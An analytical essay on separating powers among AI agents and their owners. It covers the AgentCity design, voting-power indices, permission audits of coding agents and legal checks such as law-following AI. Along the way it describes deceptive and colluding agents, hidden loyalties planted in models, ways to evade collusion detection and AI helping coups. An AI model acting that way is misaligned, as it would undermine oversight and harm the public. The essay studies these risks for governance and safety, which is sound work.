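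## Dividing lawmaking, execution and judgment among agents

A company that runs an exchange for agents may write the rules, apply them and decide complaints about them. Constitutions usually give these jobs to different bodies so that each can check abuses by the others. *Why AI Needs a Separation of Powers* (Mann, 2026) argues for a similar division when one algorithm sets its own rules, carries them out and judges the results. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) calls this combination a "Logic Monopoly" and cites a simulated economy in which 31 per cent of agents became deceptive during a crisis and gained wealth much faster than honest ones.

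Ruan and Zhang developed the idea into a detailed design, AgentCity, in April 2026. Agents write the rules for each task as smart contracts, which are programs on a public ledger that no single participant can quietly alter. Fixed software executes the contracts, and humans judge disputes. In an earlier paper, Ruan had assigned disputes to a "Judicial DAO", a court organised on the ledger.

Both designers work for the NetX Foundation, which is building the system. NetX's *The Road Ahead* says that "the only question" about the coming agent economy "is whether it will have a government", and that NetX is building one. Some of the evidence that such a system is needed also comes from the foundation. In *Governance by Design*, Ruan checked OpenClaw, a large network of independently run agents, for 64 functions that he thinks a society needs, and found at most 19 per cent of them there.

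### One task from proposal to payment

Suppose the factory and its neighbours hire agents to monitor the town's air. A hundred agents with various owners have registered, and each owner has paid a deposit. One agent proposes dividing the work into collecting sensor readings, analysing them and writing a report. Once five agents sponsor the proposal, a clerk agent publishes data on past performance, and the agents take a straw poll and discuss the options for up to three rounds.

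At least 60 of the hundred agents must then vote. Each agent casts one ballot ranking all the proposals, and the proposal that beats the most others in head-to-head comparisons wins. Software checks that the plan stays within budget, needs only skills that the agents have, puts the steps in a workable order and keeps the branches separate. Another clerk turns the plan into a smart contract by filling in a template, and a program checks that the contract matches what the agents approved.

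Agents now bid for each step. The software scores a bid as

0.6 × reputation × fit + 0.4 × (1 − price/budget),

where fit measures how well the agent's skills match the task. Suppose the analysis has a budget of $1,000. An established agent with a reputation of 0.9 and a fit of 0.8 bids $800 and scores 0.51. A newcomer with the same skills starts with a reputation of 0.5, so it would have to bid less than $320 to win. The established agent also earns a 20 per cent bonus. A separate rule limits how much of the work one agent can win, but the default still allows almost two thirds.

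Before anyone checks the analysis, the winner must record a cryptographic fingerprint of its activity log on the ledger, so that it cannot rewrite the log later. A monitoring program compares the winner's behaviour with its usual pattern. Other agents repeat the work if the task is valuable enough, and people examine contested results. If the step fails, the agents can revise the plan up to three times.

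If the monitor detects something unusual, such as invented readings, the software freezes the task and sends the record to a panel of people. The ledger links every agent, and any agents it creates, to a human owner, so the panel can punish the owner by taking some of the deposit.

| Branch | What it can see | What it cannot do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lawmaking: the agents, helped by clerks | Proposals, arguments and past performance | Change the voting procedure or the basic rules |
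| Execution: fixed software and the agents it hires | The contract, bids, reputations and activity logs | Change a task's rules or skip a check |
| Judgment: a human panel | The record of what the agents did | Run the system that produces the record |

The branches are not fully separate, because the human panel can also amend the constitution. The agents write only the rules for tasks, and humans write everything above that level. The people who supply the capital also define the economy's purpose. They may have to supply more capital, since the designers estimate that at the default settings the treasury would take in $51,000 a month and pay out $98,700.

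### An experiment without results

Before running the main experiment, Ruan and Zhang published their predictions and the results that would refute them. In the experiment, 200 agents share a pool of resources for 200 rounds and try to finish ten projects of 25 tasks each without exhausting the pool. The designers instruct 60 per cent of the agents to be cooperative, 25 per cent to be self-interested and 15 per cent to be hostile.

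The first experiment compares four arrangements: no rules, rules that appear only in the agents' instructions, smart contracts without financial incentives, and the full system. Each runs ten times. A second experiment compares the full system with no rules, using 50 to 1,000 agents.

Halfway through the main experiment, 15 hostile agents are added, five of which vote as a bloc, 20 agents with good reputations are removed, and one finished project is declared a failure. The paper predicts that the full system will complete more than 80 per cent of the projects, while agents without rules will complete fewer than 40 per cent.

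The researchers published the design while the experiment was still running, so they had no results for any of these predictions. They had run only pilot studies with five agents, which showed that the set-up could work.

Even good results would leave the human branch untested, because a program with fixed rules stands in for the human panel. The program cannot get tired or take bribes, and it cannot rely too heavily on an AI summary the way the arbitrator in Québec did.

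The test for voting blocs is also weak. The five agents submit identical rankings, which makes them as easy to detect as possible. Under the designers' strict statistical threshold, the software would have to catch the bloc in all ten runs to pass. If its true detection rate is 80 per cent, its chance of passing is only 11 per cent, although Ruan and Zhang put it at 55 per cent.

### Owners, clerks and judges

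AgentCity depends on most owners acting in good faith. Those who don't may still behave if cheating costs more than it brings in. The condition is

chance of being caught × deposit × share forfeited > gain from cheating.

If an owner could gain $300 by breaking a rule, has a one-in-four chance of being caught and would forfeit half the deposit, the deposit must be more than $2,400 to make the violation unprofitable on average. When detection is weak, the system needs large deposits, which shut out poorer owners.

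The four clerk agents register members, run debates, supply evidence and write contracts. Ruan and Zhang treat them as trustworthy and leave corrupt clerks to later work. The automatic comparison should detect a clerk that changes an approved plan. It would not detect a clerk that publishes true but selective performance data before a vote, and such a clerk could influence every project in the city without breaking a rule.

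To find colluding voters, the software looks for agents whose rankings are too similar. But agents built on the same model may rank proposals alike without colluding, and colluders could escape detection by agreeing on their first choice and randomising the rest. The designers plan to test that tactic separately.

Ruan and Zhang recommend a panel of seven people whose deposits add up to the value of the project. By their formula, bribing five of the seven would cost at least 71 per cent of that value, which they say makes bribery irrational. That cost would deter someone who stood to gain half the project's value, but not someone who could take all of it. Removing a panel member also requires five votes, so five bribed members could protect each other unless the design's watchdog could overrule them. Ruan and Zhang accept that the system has no defence if the panel and most of the agents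 turn bad together.

### Whether agents should write the rules

Agents may also be poor lawmakers. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Phan Xuan) compares rules that agents agreed among themselves with rules found by an outside optimisation process. Across 180 simulation runs, the outside rules worked significantly better when agents had to act together, and neither kind helped when two agents traded. But whoever decides what the outside process should optimise gains the power that the agents lose.

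*Can AI agents make law?* (2026) points out that assemblies of language models have no democratic mandate. AgentCity partly avoids this objection by leaving the constitution to humans, but the factory's neighbours would still live with task rules they had not voted on, and could read the contracts on the ledger only if they understood code. Schneider, in *Constitutional agents for online governance*, warns that people exploit clear rules against their spirit, and that complicated rules may give technical experts more power.

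Dividing work among agents can also make the results worse. *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* (Fei, Guo and Xiao, 2026) organised agents after seven historical governments and gave each arrangement the same 23 short office tasks. The table gives the average score for four of the arrangements and for a single agent, on three models that are now old.

| Arrangement | MiniMax M2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
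| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | 31% | 22% | 64% |
| United States: five reviews, any of which can end the task | 43% | 13% | 51% |
| Tang China: one review, which can send work back | 88% | 22% | 27% |
| Edo Japan: four units working in parallel | 84% | 12% | 88% |
| Mongol Empire: a chain of command without reviews | 59% | 67% | 46% |

The American arrangement did poorly because a rejection at any of the five reviews ended the task. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10 per cent of good work, only 59 per cent survives all five. In the Tang arrangement, the reviewer running on Kimi approved nothing in 18 of the 23 tasks. AgentCity's limit of three revisions should prevent such loops of rejection and revision. On a second set of longer tasks, the best and worst arrangements were no more than 12 percentage points apart.

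These scores measure finished work, so a reviewer lowers them as much by stopping a harmful plan as by stopping a good one. They show how much reviews can reduce that work, but an experiment on abuse of power would have to include agents that try to abuse it.

### Votes that money can buy

Many organisations, known as decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), already govern themselves through smart contracts. Members vote on shared funds or software, usually with one vote per token, and can delegate their votes. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (2026) measured delegated votes in 52 DAOs and found that the largest delegate typically held 42 per cent of them and the five largest held 89 per cent. In the median DAO, two delegates were enough for a majority. Delegates could combine their votes in this way, but the figures are not evidence that they do.

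Some large DAOs are less concentrated. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) found that it took 16 delegates to control half the delegated votes in Uniswap and 13 in Compound, but only one in ENS. These counts may overstate how many people hold power, because one person can vote under several names. According to Whale Alert's *ECB Study Concludes DeFi DAOs Aren't as Decentralized as They Claim* (2026), a European Central Bank staff paper could not identify about a third of the top voters in four DAOs in 2022 and 2023. The 100 largest holders had more than 80 per cent of the tokens in each DAO.

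*Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance* explains how tradable votes can harm small holders. Someone can buy enough tokens to pass a proposal that benefits them in the short term, even if it damages the service for everyone else. Small holders are too dispersed to stop it. DL News describes a dispute in the Aave DAO in which critics accused the founder, Stani Kulechov, of deciding contested votes with his own large holding.

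AgentCity gives each agent one vote, however large its deposit, but one owner can have several agents. If only 60 of the town's hundred agents vote, the minimum required, an owner with 31 of them could choose the winning proposal. An owner could therefore buy votes by paying deposits on more agents, much as people buy votes in a DAO by buying tokens. The ledger would show who owned the 31 agents, unless the owner had registered them under other people's names. A limit on votes per owner would therefore be more useful than the present limit on tasks per agent.

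### A constitution for a building

A fair vote among agents still leaves out people who have no agent. None of the four checks on a new AgentCity plan covers harm to outsiders, although humans could add such a rule to the later check on finished work. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) proposes a constitution for agents that run buildings and city services, and makes protecting absent people one of its main purposes.

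The parties can change ordinary rules, such as a range of office temperatures, between themselves. Changing an entrenched rule requires notice, the consent of every class of party and human approval. Ghoroghi would entrench a rule when the worst harm from leaving it open to change, which usually falls on people who are absent, exceeds the worst harm from making it rigid. A separate system, the verifier, checks every command against both kinds of rule before any equipment moves.

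Ghoroghi gives the example of an office building on a summer afternoon. At 13:20, the electricity grid's agent offers to pay for a 120-kilowatt cut in power use between 14:00 and 16:00. The ordinary rules keep rooms between 21 and 26 degrees Celsius, but the tenants' agent may raise the upper limit by one degree in exchange for compensation. An entrenched rule forbids temperatures above 28 degrees.

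The building's agent proposes cutting 150 kilowatts, because a bigger cut pays more. The verifier predicts a peak of 27.5 degrees, give or take 1.2. It checks the worst case, 28.7 degrees, against entrenched rules and refuses. The agent then proposes cooling the building beforehand and cutting only 120 kilowatts. The predicted peak is now 26.7 degrees and the worst case 27.9, so the verifier accepts, 47 seconds after the original request.

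The numbers are illustrative, and Ghoroghi has not built the system. Unlike a fine, the verifier stops a forbidden command from running at all. In the factory town, a similar verifier could enforce an emissions limit that neither the factory nor the residents' agents could bargain away. This works only where every command has to pass through the verifier. It can block a valve from opening, but it cannot similarly stop a mediator from slanting its advice.

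A system that can block any command is itself powerful, and its mistakes can be hard to find. Thermometers will show the excess heat if it wrongly allows a command, but if it wrongly refuses one, nobody can measure what would have happened. Ghoroghi therefore wants public records, compensation for errors and appeals to an independent body in which people decide. He also worries that agents will learn the safety margin and stay just inside it, so he would limit how often they can resubmit a plan. Someone still has to choose the 28-degree limit, which he calls a political choice. Tenants may also have to rely on agents they did not commission.

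### AI as a fourth actor

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) looks for checks across society instead of among agents. It treats some AI systems as a fourth actor beside people, the state and enterprises. An AI system qualifies if others have to plan around it, treat its outputs as decisions that need a response, and cannot easily bypass it. A market does not qualify because it has no identifiable centre that issues decisions.

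The paper examines how each of four actors affects the others through economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical power. An AI that ranks search results has epistemic power, for example, because it influences what people know. The paper proposes a federal system of checks and balances among the four actors. The proposal is limited to liberal democracies with market economies because it needs institutions that can already spread power.

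By this test, the town's mediator would be an actor only as long as the residents had no practical alternative to it. The test is useful for identifying systems that have become hard to avoid, even when the law still treats them as products. It is less useful for finding out whose wishes a system carries out, and treating a biased mediator as a separate actor could draw attention away from the operator who instructed it. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues say that their argument does not depend on AI having consciousness or legal personhood, and compare AI with companies, which the law treats as actors for practical reasons. But a company has assets that a court can seize, while an AI system usually has only what its owner gives it.

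### Whoever configures the agents

Shariff (2026), in *The Authority Resolution Framework*, argues that AI agents shift power within an organisation to whoever controls their objectives and permissions. For example, if a company's purchasing manager officially chooses suppliers, but an engineer has told the AI purchasing agent to consider only price, the engineer has made much of the decision.

Shariff proposes measuring the gap between documented and actual authority by comparing decision records with the official rules, mapping who influences whom, and interviewing staff. A further audit would examine who can change an agent's design. Business, technical and governance staff would each have to approve the result, because each can spot errors the others miss. He has not yet tested the method.

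His argument applies to AgentCity because its voters, clerks and monitoring programs all depend on someone's choices. If most owners keep the default settings of one AI company's agent, that company influences most of the votes. The ledger would still list the owners, and they would lose their deposits for behaviour the company caused. Ruan and Zhang suggest using models from several providers, but models from different developers often make the same mistakes.

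Human constitutions have a similar weakness when one party appoints the legislators, officials and judges. But those people can change their minds in office, as judges sometimes do when they rule against the president who appointed them. Agents are easier to control, because their developer can retrain them all at once. A constitution for agents would therefore need rules about who may change the models and instructions in each branch, and a way to stop one company from changing them all.

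## Measuring whether authority is actually divided

A constitution for agents can name separate branches and still let one company or agent act alone. Checking for this means working out which people and agents could bring about each decision, which can differ a good deal from what job titles or vote shares suggest.

### When 49 votes are worth no more than one

Suppose a board oversees the town's mediator. The residents' representative has 50 votes, the factory has 49 and the company that runs the mediator has 1. A proposal needs 51 votes to pass. *Power in Weighted Voting Systems* (Brodie, 2011) uses these numbers to show how much power can differ from vote share.

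The Banzhaf index measures power by how often a voter is critical, meaning that a winning group would lose without that voter. On this board, three groups can win.

| Winning group | Votes | Residents critical? | Factory critical? | Company critical? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Residents and factory | 99 | Yes | Yes | – |
| Residents and company | 51 | Yes | – | Yes |
| All three | 100 | Yes | No | No |
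| Times critical | | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The voters are critical five times in all, so the residents have 3/5 of the power, and the factory and the company have 1/5 each. The factory has 48 more votes than the company but no more power, because the residents can reach 51 votes with either partner.

In *Voting Power*, Napel (2017) gives another example, in which three voters hold 48, 37 and 15 per cent of the votes and a simple majority wins. Any two of them can pass a proposal, so all three have equal power. A voter can also have votes but no power. In a Moravian University teaching example about a county board near New York City, three of the six districts are never critical, so their votes cannot change any result.

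Lionel Penrose proposed the measure in 1946, and John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1965. Penrose's version is the probability that a voter decides the outcome if everyone votes independently and is equally likely to vote yes or no. On the mediator's board, that probability is 3/4 for the residents and 1/4 for each of the others. The assumption is reasonable for judging a rule before anyone knows what the votes will be about, but real voters have allies. If the company always sides with the factory, the two form a bloc of 50 votes, and neither the bloc nor the residents can pass anything without the other. The residents' share of the power falls from 3/5 to 1/2, although each member still has the same number of votes.

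*Voting-Bloc Entropy* (Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) adjusts for such alliances in DAOs. It uses past votes to group members who tend to agree into blocs, then measures how evenly the blocs share the tokens. In the Uniswap DAO, members hold a preliminary vote before the binding one. The average scores correspond to a largest bloc with about 58 per cent of the tokens in preliminary votes and 63 per cent in binding ones. A measure based only on who owns the tokens would not show this difference. But the preliminary vote exists to help members agree, so a larger bloc afterwards may mean only that some members persuaded others.

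Low turnout also gives large holders more power than their share of tokens. Fábrega and colleagues calculate that if half of all tokens go unused and the smaller voters favour a proposal by two to one, large holders with 12.6 per cent of all tokens could defeat it.

### The smallest group that can act

AI agents usually act through permissions instead of votes, so there may be no vote shares to count. In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) start from outcomes, such as deleting a protected file. For each outcome, they look for every group of people, AI agents or both that can bring it about, but only if every member takes part. The mediator's board has two such groups for passing a proposal: the residents with the factory, and the residents with the company.

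The main example is a bank that owes a client compensation. In one version of the bank, the case handler has no access to payments, so the system cannot pay the client. In another, the handler can pay directly. In the third, the handler can only request a payment, and a payment reviewer has to approve it.

Chen and colleagues derive three measures from these groups:

- System authority is the share of the listed outcomes that at least one group can bring about.
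- Separation is the number of participants in the smallest group for each achievable outcome, averaged over those outcomes.
- A participant's authority is 1 divided by the size of the smallest such group that includes the participant, averaged over all the listed outcomes. An outcome the participant cannot help bring about counts as zero.

| Version of the bank | Who can pay the client | System authority | Separation | Handler's authority | Reviewer's authority |
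| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handler has no access | Nobody | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| Handler pays directly | Handler alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| Reviewer must approve | Handler and reviewer together | 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Giving the handler access increases what the bank can do. Adding the reviewer does not change what the bank can do, but it requires two people to act together.

### What the settings of three coding agents changed

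Chen and colleagues applied these measures to 13 configurations of OpenCode, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, which are agents that write code and run programs on a user's computer. The 599 listed outcomes ranged from reading private files to granting access and releasing software. The table gives eight of the configurations, two of which share a row because their results were identical.

| Configuration | Outcomes possible | Possible for one participant alone | Average number needed | Main assistant's authority |
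| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex, user approves | 597 | 318 | 1.47 | 0.76 |
| Codex, AI reviewer approves | 597 | 318 | 1.47 | 0.76 |
| Codex, full access | 599 | 599 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OpenCode, building or planning | 537 | 537 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Gemini, default | 552 | 79 | 1.86 | 0.53 |
| Gemini, default with AI reviewer | 552 | 11 | 2.84 | 0.34 |
| Gemini, planning | 76 | 69 | 1.09 | 0.12 |

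Giving Codex "full access" mainly meant that it could bring about every outcome alone, up from 53 per cent. Full access added only two outcomes. When the user had to approve, Codex could bring about 318 outcomes alone and 279 only with the user, so its authority was (318 + 279/2)/599, or 0.76.

By the same figures, the user could veto 279 outcomes in the approval mode and none with full access. Repeating this count over time would show whether automation is removing people who can limit power.

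The names of the settings did not reliably indicate how much they restricted the system. OpenCode's planning mode limits how the main agent can edit files, but it allowed the same 537 outcomes as the building mode, and a single participant could produce each one. Gemini's planning mode cut the number of outcomes from 552 to 76. A restriction reduces what a system can do only if it closes every route to an outcome, and it increases the separation of authority only if every remaining route requires more participants.

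### Duplicating authority and dividing it

Adding an agent divides authority only if its consent is necessary, because only then does it become harder for one agent to act unchecked. An added agent that can do the same things alone duplicates authority, so the number of agents doesn't show whether authority is divided.

In Codex, the main assistant could create other assistants with as much authority as itself. OpenCode's four kinds of helper agent all had as much authority as its main assistant, including one whose only job was to explore code. Some helpers in Gemini had much less authority than the main assistant. By contrast, adding an AI reviewer to Gemini's most permissive mode cut the assistant's authority from 0.92 to 0.47 and gave the reviewer 0.45.

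The difference matters when a participant might misbehave. Suppose a bank has ten handlers who can each pay clients directly, and each has a 1 per cent chance of making a corrupt payment in a given year. The chance that at least one does is almost 10 per cent. If a corrupt payment instead needs both a particular handler and a particular reviewer, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of agreeing to it, the chance is one in 10,000.

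Duplication also makes refusal less effective, because a manager whose order one handler rejects can ask the next, and a ruler with a thousand interchangeable AI officials need not worry about losing one. But duplication also protects people from obstruction. A reviewer who can block a legitimate payment has power over the client, who would be better off with a second handler.

Competing mediators duplicate authority, whereas designs with separate branches divide it. Competition helps a town leave a bad mediator but does not stop that mediator from biasing a settlement before the town leaves. Separate branches might prevent this, but they would also let each branch veto good settlements.

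### Markets, agencies and states

To apply these measures to a market, an investigator would list outcomes such as raising every town's fees, cutting off a town's service or reading its confidential figures. Suppose ten mediation firms each serve a tenth of the towns, and all rent one developer's model. The developer could by itself bias every town's settlements, though someone looking only at market shares would conclude that all ten firms had to act together. The investigator therefore has to check who supplies the firms as well as how much each one sells.

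Owners matter too, because someone with 51 per cent of a holding company that owns 51 per cent of the developer can control the developer with a stake worth only 26 per cent of it. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods for finding both such controllers and companies that gain power because others have to deal through them. The relevant contracts are often private, so a regulator would need the legal right to see them.

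Government agencies can build on a related practice, segregation of duties, which means that no one person should control every step of a sensitive task. GAO, the US government's audit office, includes it in the *Federal Internal Control Standards* it publishes for federal agencies. An agency could list outcomes such as ending a family's benefits and identify which staff, contractors and AI systems would have to act to bring about each one. Checking every possible group would quickly become impractical, since even 20 participants form about a million groups. Chen and colleagues reduce the work by treating participants with the same permissions as one class, so 5,000 clerks who share permissions could need only one entry. The agency would have to repeat the exercise when its software or permissions changed.

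A state is harder to measure, because law restrains people less reliably than software permissions restrain an agent. A president may legally need the legislature's consent to postpone an election, but in practice need only a few generals and the soldiers who obey them. An analyst would therefore need to count both the people whose consent the law requires and the people who would actually have to cooperate. Automating the army could leave the first number unchanged while reducing the second from thousands of soldiers to a few people who control the machines. Nobody can safely test the second number by experiment, so analysts would have to estimate it using judgment and evidence from past coups.

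### Reviewers who approve almost everything

Chen and colleagues count a required reviewer as a full participant even if the reviewer never reads the requests. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over decisions). In their model, a superior who has not studied the options approves an informed subordinate's proposal, because choosing blindly would probably be worse.

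Suppose an official has time to study 10 per cent of cases, and the AI system that advises her understands 90 per cent, independently of which ones she studies. She decides 10 per cent of cases herself, the AI in effect decides 81 per cent, and nothing happens in the other 9 per cent. Yet she would count as a necessary participant in every case, because she can always overrule the AI. Aghion and Tirole add that this loss of control has a benefit, since subordinates work harder on proposals when they expect their superior to accept them.

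Approval can also become a habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission requests. The company hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6 per cent of these commands, and only about 5 per cent when they had already seen 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers may have taken less care than usual because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic also presented these results while explaining why it had made the automated check the default.

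Requiring human approval in addition to the check would have added little protection. The check missed 116 commands, and the testers caught 6 of those, leaving 110 to get through. The testers would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the check's. Adding the human would still raise the AuthorityLens count by one participant.

AI reviewers can likewise share mistakes, so a system may have far fewer effectively independent agents than the number whose approval it requires. When all nine models in Kohli's test agreed, their verdict was right only 91 per cent of the time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of AI judge. A different reviewer may still help somewhat. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text. Two reviews by the model that had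 written the pieces found 43 per cent of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's model found 57 per cent. The other model may simply have been a better reviewer.

Codex needed the same number of participants on average whether a user or an AI reviewer gave approval, even though one company supplies both the assistant and the AI reviewer. An auditor could supplement that average by planting bad requests, as Anthropic did, and reporting how many each reviewer stops and how many get past all of them.

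### Influence without permission, and outcomes nobody listed

People and organizations can influence a decision without formal authority over it. Napel notes that friendships, alliances and skill at persuasion may matter more than the voting rule in a particular decision. Fábrega and colleagues describe DAO members who vote with influential figures to protect their own reputations, because votes are public. A mediation company with one vote, or none, could also influence the board if the other members relied on its advice.

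The results also depend on the list of outcomes. Chen and colleagues give all 599 equal weight, regardless of how much harm each could do. Suppose a system requires two participants for 598 outcomes but lets one engineer, acting alone, retrain every model. It requires 1.998 participants on average, almost the same as if every outcome required two. If nobody had listed retraining, the average would be exactly 2.

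An auditor should therefore report the most dangerous outcomes separately and include changes to the models, permissions and rules. The people who run a system know most about what it can do, but they have reasons to leave awkward outcomes off the list. Residents who live with the mediator's settlements and rivals who want to replace it have more reason to add them.

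## Legal and institutional checks on those who own the systems

A constitution for AI agents does little to restrain an engineer who can retrain them all, or the chief executive who gives her orders. Restraints on these people have to come from laws, contracts, other institutions, or models that refuse some of their owners' instructions. Each restraint also depends on somebody who could remove it, often the person it is supposed to restrain.

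### Selling the models that companies use internally

Cotra would require AI companies to sell any model they use internally, so that a small lead could not grow into a large one. Cotra adds that a third party would have to verify compliance. A legislature would have to pass the rule and could later repeal it.

A company could follow such a rule without sharing much. If it sold its best model but reserved 95 per cent of its computing power for itself, it could run 19 copies for every one its customers ran. It could also charge a price that only large companies could pay, or sell a version that refuses requests its own staff can make. The rule would need to cover capacity, price and restrictions as well.

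Selling everything would also spread dangerous abilities. A model that finds flaws in a bank's software is useful to thieves as well as the bank. Forethought recommends a different rule for each kind of ability.

| Ability | Who should have access |
| --- | --- |
| Designing weapons and running military systems | Few people, with several government bodies overseeing development and use |
| Hacking | First the people who secure critical systems, then others; several parties monitor use |
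| AI research | The developer's employees and outside auditors |
| Political and military strategy | Usually everyone; otherwise employees, board members, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments |

The two proposals differ most on AI research. Under Forethought's rule, employees and auditors could use the best models to look for hidden loyalties, but rival companies would get no help in catching up. Cotra's rule would help rivals catch up, but it would also help anyone who wanted to build a dangerous model. Forethought also considers letting nobody use the most dangerous abilities. This works only if nobody can bypass the safeguards, because the first person to do so would be the only one with those abilities.

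### Dividing decisions inside one project

A government might instead merge the leading developers into one national project, which could improve security and end the race between them. Forethought advises against this unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. A single project would have no rivals to check its models. Its own AI systems would have to do much of the auditing, and they might share the hidden loyalty they were supposed to detect.

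If a government goes ahead anyway, Forethought wants several organisations to sell access to the project's models, and wants legislative committees, courts and ideally allied countries to oversee the project. Formal rules would forbid using the models to benefit one person or party, and no official could make the main decisions alone.

Forethought also proposes dividing the technical work, whether in a national project or a company. Different human teams would control different stages of a model's development, even after AI could do all the work, and several people would review the code. Straight after training, staff would record a digital fingerprint of the model, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the model, and store copies in several places. A matching fingerprint would later show that nobody had altered the model since training, but it wouldn't rule out tampering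 during training.

Countries could also share decisions. Forethought cites the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which the United States and Britain agreed that neither would use atomic bombs against anyone else without the other's consent. Britain gave up that veto in 1948, when only the United States had the bomb. A country is more likely to keep its veto if the others still need something from it. According to Stead and Hobbs, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the world's most advanced semiconductors, so the countries that build leading models currently depend heavily on Taiwan, which does not build them.

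Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power. It expects that those requiring another party's agreement would last longer, and thinks some leaders would consider a coup only if they saw an easy opportunity.

### AI that obeys the law

Cotra also proposes requiring companies to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls that stop the chief executive from secretly retraining them. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) develops this idea and warns of "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to their principals and willing to break the law for them. Punishing the principal afterwards may not be enough, especially if the principal is an official with influence over the police or prosecutors. The paper proposes giving AI agents legal duties without making them legal persons with rights.

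Refusal of illegal orders matters most in armies, where such orders can end a democracy. Suppose each of 100 soldiers has a 5 per cent chance of refusing an illegal order, independently of the others. The chance that at least one refuses is 99.4 per cent, and a single refusal may be enough to expose a plot. If 100 robots run on one model and all respond the same way, a 5 per cent chance of refusal leaves a 95 per cent chance that they all obey. But a model that reliably refused would leave the commander with no robots to carry out the order, which is better protection than most human armies offer.

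Forethought suggests adding checks that don't rely on the model's judgment. Each officer could command only a few autonomous weapons, so that a general would still need the cooperation of human subordinates. Alternatively, a large group of weapons could act only on orders that several people had approved, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders. Forethought also proposes an off switch that works independently of the neural network. More tentatively, it suggests banning autonomous weapons from firing on their own country's citizens, which would leave human soldiers to deal with any uprising.

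An AI system that follows the law can still help someone prepare a coup if the law has gaps. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company trains an AI system to do engineering work and follow any legal instruction. The company rejects broader ethical limits because they would make the system less productive. The system then agrees to build a hidden loyalty into the next model, since this is unethical but not illegal. A legislature could outlaw that act in advance, but it would have to anticipate many other harmful acts as well.

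Rulers can also change the laws that AI systems are built to follow. In a dictatorship, a system that followed every decree would make the dictator stronger. In a democracy, a president could persuade the legislature to widen emergency powers before using the army. Law-following AI is therefore most useful where independent courts and free elections already limit what the law can permit.

### AI that refuses its own developer

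Some developers have written broader limits. In the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even at Anthropic's request. The company compares Claude to the many soldiers, officials and employees who had to cooperate for past power grabs to succeed. It asks Claude to consider whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold that person to account, and whether the person is acting openly. In the most extreme and flagrant cases, Anthropic wants Claude to refuse no matter what arguments it hears.

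OpenAI's comparable document is its Model Spec. The September 2025 version ruled out using OpenAI's models for mass surveillance or for "eroding participation in civic processes". OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026, as *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains. The Spec's foundation is now faithfulness to human intent, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight. Human agency is another of its five values.

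Documents like these describe what a company wants, but a model may behave differently. The pricing agents, for example, colluded even though their instructions banned it. Forethought recommends that several independent groups try to make models break their rules. Another team would then attack the whole system in realistic conditions, trying to obtain a model without safeguards and to insert a hidden loyalty.

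Tests of whether a model refuses to help with a coup need many attempts. A model that refuses 99 per cent of the time has a 63 per cent chance of helping at least once in 100 independent attempts. A plotter could also divide a coup into small tasks that each look harmless, such as scheduling troop transport and drafting a press release. Testers should include legitimate requests too, because a model that refused to help with an ordinary election campaign or a lawful emergency order would also do harm.

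A model that can refuse also has power. If most ministries used the same model, it could block a lawful government by refusing orders it judged illegitimate. Anthropic limits this power by asking Claude to refuse openly, without deceiving people, sabotaging their work or resisting shutdown. These limits also allow the company to retrain a model whose refusals it dislikes, and it can do so in private. A government that dismisses a general for refusing an order, by contrast, has to find another one, and the public may hear about it.

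Publishing the rules makes this harder to hide, but only for the models they cover. Anthropic says some of its specialised models do not fully fit Claude's constitution. For sensitive uses such as AI research and the military, Forethought wants several outside parties to see the full rules and the public to see a redacted version.

Forethought also proposes that AI systems alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. Reporting a request gives the AI more power than refusing it does, and false alarms could overwhelm the people who receive the alerts. If a model handled 100 million requests a day and wrongly reported one in a million, they would receive 100 false reports a day. Alerts are more practical for a few sensitive systems, such as those that plan military operations.

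### Giving other institutions their own AI

In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar suggests giving legislatures, courts and investigative journalists access to excellent AI, so that the executive isn't the only branch of government that has it. A legislator could then check a ministry's claims about a complicated new system instead of relying on the ministry's summary. The legislature can fund this itself, which makes it hard for a president to take away. But if both branches rent their AI from one company, that company could mislead both.

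Better information helps only people who want to act on it. Hadshar worries that AI may produce so much wealth that the most powerful people can buy off those who might oppose them. Still, if she had to pick one area to work on, it would be improving people's ability to understand what is happening, because that helps against many routes to concentrated power.

Myerson would strengthen local political institutions, and his earlier paper *Federalism and Incentives for Success of Democracy* (2006) gives one reason why. He models voters who keep a corrupt president because they expect any replacement to be just as corrupt and because changing leaders is costly. With provincial elections, a governor who serves people well becomes a credible candidate for president, so the president has to behave better or face a serious rival.

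If fewer people direct large organisations, local office may be one of the few remaining ways to prove one's ability without the support of those already in power. A factory town's council could hire a new mediator and publish the resulting settlements so that other towns could judge the choice. A mayor who did this well might go on to national office.

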